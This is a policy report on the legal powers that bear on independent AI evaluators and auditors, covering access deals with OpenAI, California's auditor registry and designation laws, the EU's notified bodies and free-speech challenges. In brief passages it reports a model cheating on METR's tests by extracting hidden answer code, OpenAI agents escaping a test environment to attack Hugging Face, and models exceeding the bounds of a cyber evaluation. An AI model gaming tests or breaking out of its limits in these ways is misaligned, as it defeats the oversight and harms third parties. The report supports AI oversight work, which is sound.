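# Legal and administrative constraints on independent AI safety and audit organisations

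## Independent AI evaluators and the powers that can reach them

An independent AI evaluator is an organisation outside the companies that develop AI models. It tests what those models can do, how they behave or how well their safeguards hold. An auditor is also independent of the developer, but it checks the developer's systems, controls or claims against a stated standard or a law. The best-known organisations in the field are small and only a few years old, and developers have recently begun to give some of them inside access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

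### Evaluations and audits

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models (the most capable of their day) that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The developer decides whether to invite testers, which version of the model they receive and how long they have. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

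METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of what such work produces. OpenAI supplied the model along with its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR (2026) considered neither figure robust. It still judged, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model fell short of the level at which OpenAI's safety policy treats AI self-improvement as a critical risk.

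An audit has a narrower purpose, which is to report whether a developer meets a written requirement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best where there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. Most AI auditing in the United States is still voluntary, so companies choose whether to buy it.

When a law makes an audit compulsory, it sets the scope and may also restrict who can do the work. The auditor then depends less on the developer's goodwill and more on the state's recognition, which an agency can refuse. A voluntary evaluator does not depend on official approval, but it has no legal right of access to what it wants to evaluate.

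In practice the two activities overlap. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is voluntary, yet it consists of checking four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers.

### Who does the work

Evaluators come in several legal forms. METR is a non-profit, while Apollo Research recently became a company. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses projects without their own legal status, to become a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit business whose directors must consider interests beyond those of shareholders. Apollo cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and it set up a separate team to build safety products. Much larger firms also do evaluations, including Booz Allen, a defence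 and technology contractor that tests AI systems for clients (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026).

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models built HELM, a suite of public tests for language models. A university centre of this kind is usually not a separate legal entity, so the university's administrators sign its contracts and hold its grants.

Governments also run their own evaluators, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which is part of a ministry. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, surveyed developers, OpenAI named the British institute, its American counterpart and three private laboratories, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Public and private evaluators are not wholly separate, since the British institute partners with METR and helps fund it.

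### METR and its access to developers

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022. The non-profit grew out of the evaluation work of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. In September 2023 the team, then called ARC Evals, announced that it would become independent, according to Business Standard. Its best-known finding is that the length of tasks AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months over six years.

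METR has since moved from testing models towards examining the companies that build them. In 2026 it published a risk assessment that drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With Redwood Research, another non-profit, it investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR says it also staged attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find weak points, and assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

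Work of this kind needs a developer's consent. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but that they have given it access to models and large amounts of free usage. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI at first allowed the researchers two days on site for the Hugging Face investigation, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

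METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR thought it reasonable for a developer to check for leaks of confidential material, and said the review had not changed its conclusions. It also said OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore cautioned against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

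The embedded assessments of November 2026 give assessors more access to OpenAI, but less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

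### Permission to do the work

Legal powers can affect an evaluator's or auditor's permission to do the work, its legal existence and tax status, its money, the information it needs or holds, and how it runs its tests. These powers differ considerably in who holds them and how much damage they can do.

A legislature decides whether evaluators need official permission for their work, and an agency usually applies the rule. This permission takes four main forms, which are easy to confuse.

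- Registration is entry on an official list. It may be voluntary or a condition of doing the work. California's Assembly Bill 1405, for example, sets up a state registry of AI auditors.
- Licensing makes an activity unlawful for anyone without the authority's permission. The ordinary example comes from outside AI: US states license the accountants who sign audits of company accounts.
- Designation is an authority's decision that a body meets set criteria and may hold a recognised status. Under California's Senate Bill 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation.
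- Accreditation is a specialist body's finding that an organisation is competent to do a certain kind of work, normally against a technical standard. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this for testing laboratories of many kinds.

An organisation that loses a licence must stop the licensed work. One that loses a designation or an accreditation can often continue without the title, although clients who need the title for legal reasons will go elsewhere. In each case the organisation still exists and can do other work, so an auditor that fails to win designation can still publish research on AI models.

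While the US arrangements stay voluntary, informal approval also matters. Curi described a contest over who will become the trusted evaluators, and reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading developers. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its effort into risks from AI. METR responds that it takes no money from frontier developers. An evaluator passed over for such reasons has no formal decision to appeal. Developers can also exclude individuals. OpenAI, for example, must approve each member of Transluce's team before work begins.

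### Legal existence and tax status

A US non-profit corporation exists under state law. The state's attorney general supervises its charitable assets and, in serious cases, can ask a court to dissolve it. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, separately oversees its tax status. An organisation that loses 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities, still exists, but it may owe tax on its income. Its donors can also no longer deduct their gifts, so donations may fall.

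The clearest recent example of attorneys general using their influence over legal form involves OpenAI, a developer rather than an evaluator. In October 2025, the company reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its change to a more traditional for-profit structure, as The Fletcher School recounts.

A public benefit corporation such as Apollo Research has no charitable tax exemption to lose. A government institute does not need one, but ministers can merge it, give it a new task or shut it down. A university can do much the same to a research centre.

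### Money

Donors and clients can withdraw their money for any reason. Governments can also end their own grants and contracts, or impose duties such as registration and reporting on evaluators that receive money from abroad. Either government action usually raises an evaluator's costs or shrinks its programme, but closes it only when it has no other income. An evaluator with one large funder is therefore much more exposed than one with twenty.

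A developer can still influence an evaluator that refuses its money, because testing large models takes a great deal of computing. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If a developer stopped such help, the evaluator would have to find the money elsewhere or run fewer tests.

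### Information

Government agencies can compel an evaluator to hand over information. Developers can withhold information from an evaluator or forbid it to publish what they share. Both powers ultimately depend on the courts, which enforce agency orders and private contracts.

NDTV Profit reported in *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* that the US Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, was expected to examine METR as part of a wider inquiry into AI developers. Complying with an order to produce documents requires spending on lawyers and takes staff time, though the order does not close the organisation. An evaluator has the additional problem that many of the documents contain other companies' secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts what it knows about unreleased models to the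 researchers directly involved. A developer that expected such material to end up with an agency might well share less of it.

Developers routinely use the second power through contracts. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may ask it to remove other non-public information from the report. Transluce keeps the right to say publicly if these limits meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give the full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Terms like these block particular publications but don't restrict the rest of the evaluator's work.

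### The conduct of tests

Some tests involve conduct, such as trying to break into a computer system, that would be unlawful or a breach of contract in other circumstances. Legislatures write the computer misuse laws that prosecutors and courts apply, and developers add their own terms of use. A developer can end a test at once by cutting off access, while a court can order the evaluator to stop or pay for damage.

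OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity evaluation. Evaluators sometimes run these tests with lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying capabilities, so a mistake in the set-up can harm people who never agreed to take part.

### Cost and delay

An authority can stop a small evaluator's work without banning it. METR had around 35 employees in 2026, so an order for documents that occupied six of them would take up about a sixth of its staff. A large contractor can pass such an order to its legal department, but at a small evaluator the people who know where the documents are and what they mean tend to be the researchers.

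Delay can do as much harm as cost, because the chance to test a model does not last. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI runs for six weeks. If the team had to wait three months for official approval, the pilot would end before the approval came, even if the agency meant no harm and granted it in full. Similarly, if a test planned for the last weeks before a model's release were delayed, its results could come too late to inform the release decision. Developers can also cause delays. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles that OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible where a finding would help attackers, but it also means the public learns of problems later.

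Barnes has said that METR's difficulty is finding enough researchers, not raising funds, even with salaries of up to $503,000. METR could probably pay for good lawyers, but it would have much more trouble replacing the research time its staff spent helping them.

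## California's registration and designation of AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered people from doing one kind of audit. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary status, independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, unlike the law Illinois enacted in July. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both California laws while pressing Congress for national rules, according to MLex (2026).

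The registry does not exist yet, so the agency has not registered, refused or removed anyone.

### Which audits need a registered auditor

The enacted text of AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI systems or models for a third party. It defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model that are necessary for compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Because the ban includes offering, a firm must register before it bids for the work.

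The final definition is wider than the one legislators first considered. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the bill then applied only to audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to carry out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted that no such requirement existed, so the duty to enrol would have applied to nobody. The enacted definition also covers audits that a company buys voluntarily to find out whether it complies with California law. Such an audit could already check compliance with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

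The agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, the day the ban starts. If it waits until that day, an auditor halfway through a job will have to stop until its registration goes through, and the agency has no deadline for processing applications. The agency could avoid interrupting audits by opening the registry some months early, which the law allows.

### Filings, reports and records

An auditor registers by giving the agency its business name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which it conducts covered AI audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of itself and its services in at most 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that identifies the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The auditor may black out trade secrets. It has 90 days to report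 any change that materially affects the published information.

The agency publishes these details with a registration number, which the auditor must display on every advertisement for covered AI audits. The agency must also post a statement next to these details that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

Registration requires no examination or minimum qualification, and the law lists no grounds on which the agency may refuse a complete application. It is much less demanding than an accountant's licence but has the same legal effect, because the work is unlawful without it. The agency may adopt regulations and further professional standards, so the entry conditions could become stricter before or after 2029.

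A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and must meet rules on independence from the company it audits. At the end of the job it gives that company a report, which must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documents needed to show their basis
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate
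- whether the company has implemented and followed its internal safety standards, so far as they fall within the audit's scope
- the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence
- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

The item on limits helps an auditor that depends on a developer's cooperation. If the developer withheld records, the auditor has a legal duty to say so in its report, and the contract can't waive that duty. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

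The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. A large accounting firm already has archives for this, but a small evaluator would have to store a developer's confidential material securely long after the model had gone out of use.

### Misconduct reports and removal

Any individual can report a registered auditor for misconduct through the agency's website, including the auditor's own employees and employees of a company that disliked an audit's findings. The auditor may not use contracts to stop its employees from reporting, or punish them for doing so. The agency keeps each report for as long as the auditor is registered, plus ten years, and shares it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it.

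After receiving a report, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. Any violation of the law is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. As worded, the law doesn't distinguish minor violations from serious ones, so an auditor could lose its registration for leaving its registration number off an advertisement as well as for falsifying results.

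An auditor's main protection is that the agency must give it written notice of the reasons for removal, and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the decision, before removing it. The auditor therefore stays registered, and can keep working, while it responds. The agency decides the form of the procedure, and the law does not specify how long the auditor has to respond, who hears the case or whether that person must be independent of the investigators.

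AB 1405 sets no fine. Its enforcement provisions apply only to registered auditors, so it is unclear what would happen to someone who conducts a covered AI audit without registering. The Attorney General would probably have to rely on general law, such as California's rules against unlawful business practices.

### Licensed accountants

Accountants licensed in California, and firms with a permit from the California Board of Accountancy, must also register before they do covered AI audits. But the law treats them as meeting its requirements on report contents and independence if they follow the state's Accountancy Act, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the institute's attestation standards, which govern formal opinions on another party's claims. Their reports must still address the subject matter that AB 1405 requires.

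Discipline also differs for accountants. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the accountant and the Board in writing. The Board then investigates under its existing procedures and reports back. It isn't clear whether the agency could remove the accountant from the AI registry in the meantime.

Legislators added this treatment in August 2026. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the Board had warned that the 2025 version could lead to overlapping regulators and inconsistent rules on who could perform audits and how. The change gives accountants an advantage over evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research, because an accountant accused of misconduct goes before a body with established procedures, while an evaluator would face an agency that has never regulated AI auditors.

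### Who would have to register

Two examples show how the definitions work. They are a reading of the statutory text, which no court or agency has yet interpreted.

A non-profit that tests whether a new model can break into computer networks and publishes the results does not need to register, because it is testing the model's capabilities, not assessing whether the developer has the controls that state law requires. This is true even if the developer supplied the model or the results alarm the public.

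Now suppose a developer hires the same non-profit to check whether it is following its published safety framework, as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires. This is a covered AI audit, so the non-profit must register before offering the service. The law treats a non-profit corporation like any other corporation and has no exemption for charities. The non-profit must register even if it works for free, because the ban on unregistered auditing covers conducting an audit as well as selling one.

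Harder cases fall between these, such as a campaign group with no client that studies a developer's public documents and publishes its conclusion that the developer has broken California law. The definition of a covered AI audit does not mention a client, and the ban applies to any "person", so the law could be read literally to require the group to register. Yet only an AI auditor can register, and an AI auditor by definition works on behalf of a third party. The duties to deliver a report and avoid conflicts are also written as if a company is under audit. The better reading is that the group falls outside the law, but the agency could settle the point in its regulations.

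METR's reviews of developers' risk assessments raise a similar difficulty. A review looks like research if it covers only how dangerous a model is, but comes close to a compliance audit if it checks whether the developer kept its published commitments. An evaluator that wanted to stay outside the registry would need to define the scope of its work carefully.

### The registration fee

The agency must set an annual fee no higher than the reasonable costs of running the scheme. In 2025 it estimated those costs at $5 million to $10 million a year, covering the website, staff, complaints and coordination with enforcement bodies. The estimate was for an earlier version of AB 1405, and the enacted law added an investigative role and moved the start date. If fees covered the whole cost and every auditor paid the same, each would owe the following.

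| Registered auditors | Fee if costs are $5 million | Fee if costs are $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 200 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The cost rule caps the fee, so the agency may charge less if the legislature pays the rest from general taxation. It might also charge small organisations less than large ones, because the law does not require equal fees.

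A fee of $100,000 is about a fifth of the highest salary at METR, which could afford it. For a university group or a three-person consultancy, it might exceed the profit on a year's compliance work. A high fee could also keep small auditors away, leaving fewer to share the same costs and raising the fee further. This risk looks greatest in the early years because, unless California makes some audits compulsory before 2029, demand for covered AI audits may be low and few auditors will have a reason to join.

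### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 works differently because auditors do not need the state's designation for any of their work. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit as a condition of operating in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the framework as voluntary. IVOs do not have to conduct compliance audits, so an evaluator that only tests models for dangerous capabilities could seek designation under SB 813 and, on the reading above, stay off the AB 1405 registry.

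SB 813 expressly includes academic institutions and non-profits among AI auditors. Applicants will submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims.

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designation. It must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help write the criteria for the organisations that assess them. Their engineers know things about the systems that few outsiders know, but may prefer criteria that suit the assessors they already work with.

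By the same date the agency must develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These have to take account of six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls into question the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
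- lapses in cybersecurity.

None of these leads automatically to termination. The fifth is the broadest, since it covers conduct outside audits and depends on an official's view of what is reasonable. An unsympathetic agency might treat METR's ties to effective altruism as a reason to doubt its objectivity. Unlike AB 1405, SB 813 does not itself require notice or an opportunity to cure, so an IVO's protection will depend largely on the procedures the agency writes.

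Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and updates its application. It also describes any change in governance policies or funding sources relevant to conflicts of interest or independence. An IVO that replaced a broad group of donors with a single technology investor would presumably have to disclose this. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

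An IVO that lost its designation could keep working, but the loss would matter more if other laws came to rely on the status. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June 2026 federal discussion draft that would require large developers to retain an IVO licensed by a federal centre. That draft is not law, and California's designation would not automatically satisfy it.

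### How SB 813 changed

The first versions of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger incentive to use an approved assessor. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A developer sued over personal injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence to liability. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, so the person suing would have had to prove otherwise.

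The enacted law has neither. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. A developer can show the court that it commissioned an audit, and the court can still find the developer careless. This makes designation less valuable commercially, but it also gives developers less reason to choose the most lenient assessor for legal protection.

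By mid-2026 the bill proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would have included people from AI businesses, academia, civil society and labour, along with the Attorney General and the president of the Board of Accountancy or their designees. The commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum compliance standard for testing whether an AI system met state law and an advanced safety standard for identifying systems that substantially exceeded it. IVOs would have applied the advanced standard.

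The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedures. Encode, an AI policy group, was concerned that the governor would appoint too many of the members.

Legislators dropped the commission and both tiers of standards, and gave the Government Operations Agency a narrower job. The agency now decides who is competent to assess AI risks and identifies existing standards for the purpose. It does not have to define how safe an AI system must be. Auditors therefore deal with a single agency under the governor instead of a board with seats for several interests.

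### The case for and against registration

Supporters mainly appeal to public trust. Deb (2026), in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence*, wrote for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, that independent, qualified experts should verify whether AI systems meet public goals the state has set. She was writing in June about the version with two tiers of standards. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy argued more modestly that registration would help the public identify auditors and judge whether to trust them. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, pointed out that companies new to AI audits would have one place to look for an auditor.

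There is also a political argument for registration. California legislators have tried several times to require independent AI audits, but they dropped the requirement from some bills, and no bill containing it had become law by July 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded from an industry letter that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and to what standard. If that is right, registration removes a reason to oppose mandatory audits, and auditors would gain work as a result.

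Registration under AB 1405 does not establish that an auditor is competent. The law requires an audit team to collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the agency does not test this before registration, so an incompetent auditor can register, pay and start work. The registry can help clients compare auditors' methods and credentials beforehand, and it lets the agency act after a complaint. The disclaimer matters because a buyer could mistake a registration number for proof of ability.

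Business groups opposed the law as premature. The Business Software Alliance argued that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and resources, and that California was choosing a solution before it had identified the problem. The Chamber of Commerce and others warned of costly and inconsistent audits. Some of these objections are inconsistent, because the groups complained that auditors lacked professional rules while opposing a bill that supplied some. They would reply that the rules are too limited to create a profession.

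Small evaluators face different problems, which the business groups had little reason to raise. The costs of the fee, the filings and the ten-year archive barely change with an auditor's size, so they take up a larger share of a small auditor's budget. The broad grounds for removal add a risk that is hard to insure against. An auditor that publishes unwelcome findings might face a complaint from the company concerned and then an investigation, which would take up researchers' time even if it ended in the auditor's favour. Notice and a chance to correct violations protect against wrongful removal but don't make up for the lost time.

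The registry looks like a modest burden for an established auditor but a barrier for a new one, and the difference depends mostly on fees and procedures the agency has yet to set. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, according to MLex. The bill has not advanced, and if it passed, a court would have to decide whether it applied to AB 1405, which imposes duties on auditors rather than developers.

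### Free-speech limits on licensing

Much of an audit consists of reading, analysing and writing, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech. An auditor might therefore argue that California cannot require it to register before giving a willing client its opinion. No court has considered this argument about AI audits, and the closest rulings concern other occupations.

The leading case is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban. The Court held by eight votes to one that the law probably violated the First Amendment when applied to talk therapy (Den Haese, *The First Amendment in Therapy*). Courts must apply strict scrutiny to such a ban, according to Bloomberg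 Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026). Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, which it usually fails to do.

The Court wrote that a law regulating the content of speech does not escape close review just because it mostly regulates conduct, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026). California therefore could not end a case simply by calling audits a business activity. But the Court also distinguished Colorado's ban from ordinary licensing laws, which have traditionally dealt with qualifications and have not dictated a professional's point of view, according to the text of the case on FindLaw. AB 1405 is closer to ordinary licensing, because its registration duty is the same whether an auditor praises or condemns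 a developer.

Federal appeals courts have reached different results on laws that require a licence to give advice or information. The Fifth Circuit ruled for Ron Hines, a Texas veterinarian who gave pet advice online, and the Supreme Court declined on 20 April 2026 to review that decision, according to the Institute for Justice's *Victory! Texas Veterinarian’s First Amendment Rights Prevail* (2026). The institute, a law firm that represented Hines, also won a Seventh Circuit case in August 2025 for Lauren Richwine. Indiana had tried to stop her from advising families on funerals without a funeral director's licence (Institute for Justice, 2025).

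On the same day in April that it left the Hines ruling in place, the Supreme Court declined to hear cases brought by other clients of the institute. In those cases, lower courts had upheld licensing laws that restricted the sale of photographs, images and information, Suderman (2026) reports. The Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it, so both lines of authority remain. Decisions of the Fifth and Seventh Circuits also do not bind federal courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

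A district court has since applied *Chiles* to halt enforcement of a Louisiana law that stopped counsellors without a psychologist's licence from describing their work as "psychological", according to the Center for Individual Rights' *Federal Court Halts Enforcement of Louisiana’s Ban on People Saying “Psychological”*. AB 1405 has no equivalent restriction, so an unregistered evaluator may call itself an AI auditor, provided it does not offer or conduct covered AI audits.

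On these rulings, a challenge to the whole of AB 1405 would probably fail. The law requires disclosure and a fee but no examination, and it regulates a paid service that clients rely on to show legal compliance. An auditor would have a stronger case against particular uses of the law. If the agency told a campaign group to register before publishing its own view that a developer had broken the law, it would be requiring permission to take part in public debate. The case would also be stronger if the agency removed an auditor for lack of objectivity based on the auditor's published opinions about AI risk, because that would look much more like the viewpoint penalty the Court rejected in *Chiles*.

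Even a good legal case might come too late to help. Hines won after 13 years of litigation, and few evaluators could delay compliance for even one year. Most would find it cheaper to register, pay the fee and argue with the agency about the details.

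## Approval of auditors in the European Union, Illinois and New York

The European Union sets stricter entry conditions for auditors of AI systems than California will. But its approval system covers AI in regulated products and biometric systems, not the frontier models that METR and Apollo Research test. The European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate those models, and developers choose most other evaluators themselves. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and will also let them choose which one. New York passed a similar requirement but dropped it before it took effect.

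### How an organisation becomes a notified body

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as safety components in medical devices and software that identifies people by their faces. Before some of these systems go on sale, an outside organisation must check them against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Organisations that an EU member state has authorised to do this are called notified bodies. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur states in *Notification* that only notified bodies may do this work. The Act calls the authorisation a designation, but it has the effect of a licence for these assessments.

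An applicant applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. Each member state must have at least one such authority, and may have its national accreditation body assess and monitor applicants (SpringLex's *Article 28 Notifying authorities*). The application describes the applicant's activities and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It includes an accreditation certificate if the applicant has one, and other documentary evidence if not.

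A notified body must have legal personality under the national law of a member state, according to RGPD's *Article 31*. This would rule out many existing evaluators in their present form. A university research centre would have to apply through the university or incorporate separately. METR, a US non-profit, would need a European entity, because the Act admits foreign organisations only from countries that have a relevant agreement with the EU.

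The applicant must also meet requirements on organisation, quality management, resources and cybersecurity, and be independent of the companies whose systems it assesses. It needs enough permanent technical, legal and scientific staff of its own to judge the work, including any part it subcontracts. The European Commission's *Article 31* also requires liability insurance unless the member state accepts the liability or carries out the assessment itself, so a private applicant will normally have to buy it.

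If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. According to Blue Note Logic, they have two weeks if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it rests on other evidence. The applicant may start work only if nobody objects. After an objection, the Commission consults the countries concerned and the applicant, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. Under *Article 30* of the Act, the Commission must address that decision to both the applicant and the member state. Because the decision is addressed to the applicant, general EU law allows a rejected applicant to ask the EU's General Court to annul it.

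After designation, the notified body must update its application documents whenever relevant changes occur, so that the authority can check that it still qualifies (*Article 29*). It must also report the certificates it issues, refuses, suspends or withdraws, and anything that affects the scope of its designation, according to SpringLex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*.

### Suspension, withdrawal and existing certificates

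A notifying authority must investigate without delay if it has sufficient reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its duties. It must tell the body the objections and let it respond. If the authority still finds a failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 36* reproduces these rules.

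Article 36 is more proportionate than California's AB 1405, under which any violation is a ground for removal. But it sets no deadline for the body's response and provides no appeal. A body that lost its designation would have to go to the ordinary administrative courts of its own country, which differ in how fast they work and whether they can suspend a decision while a case is pending.

The Commission also investigates when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If it finds that the body does not meet the requirements, it asks the member state to take corrective measures. If the state fails to do so, the Commission may suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation under Article 37. It must do this through an implementing act, which a committee of member states votes on first, so a single official can't make the decision alone.

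When a notified body loses some or all of its designation, the manufacturers that bought its certificates may be affected even if they have done nothing wrong. The body has ten days to inform them. The authority then has three months to report on the effect on certificates, and must make the body suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued.

Other certificates stay valid after a suspension or restriction if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets a timeline for putting matters right. They can also stay valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension and can still look after the existing ones. If the body cannot look after them, the manufacturer has three months to find another notified body to take over temporarily.

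When a notified body loses its designation entirely, its certificates remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems they cover pose no risk and another notified body takes immediate responsibility for those systems. The second body has 12 months to complete its assessment, so a certificate could expire up to three months before the assessment is finished. The national authority can prevent this by extending the certificate in steps of three months, up to 12 months in total.

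The main high-risk duties do not yet apply, so these provisions are largely untested for AI. They still matter to prospective auditors, because clients will ask what happens to their products if an auditor loses its approval.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and made designation easier for organisations that already assess other products. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national conformity assessment systems.

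An organisation seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can now submit one application and undergo one assessment if the product law provides for this. A designation under the AI Act then covers every listed product law under which the organisation is already designated. The organisation can also reuse documents from its earlier designations.

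Notified bodies under the product laws may also assess AI in those products before they hold an AI Act designation, if an authority has already checked them against four of the Act's requirements, including independence and competence. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months, which would end it six months before the product duties begin. The operative article sets only the application deadline, so it is unclear whether a body with a pending application could continue.

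A new annex divides designations into 22 codes. Eleven refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to types of technology, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A notified body can work only within the codes it holds. This is sensible, since skill in testing medical scanners is weak evidence of skill in testing an agent, but an organisation that wants to move into a new kind of AI has to extend its designation first.

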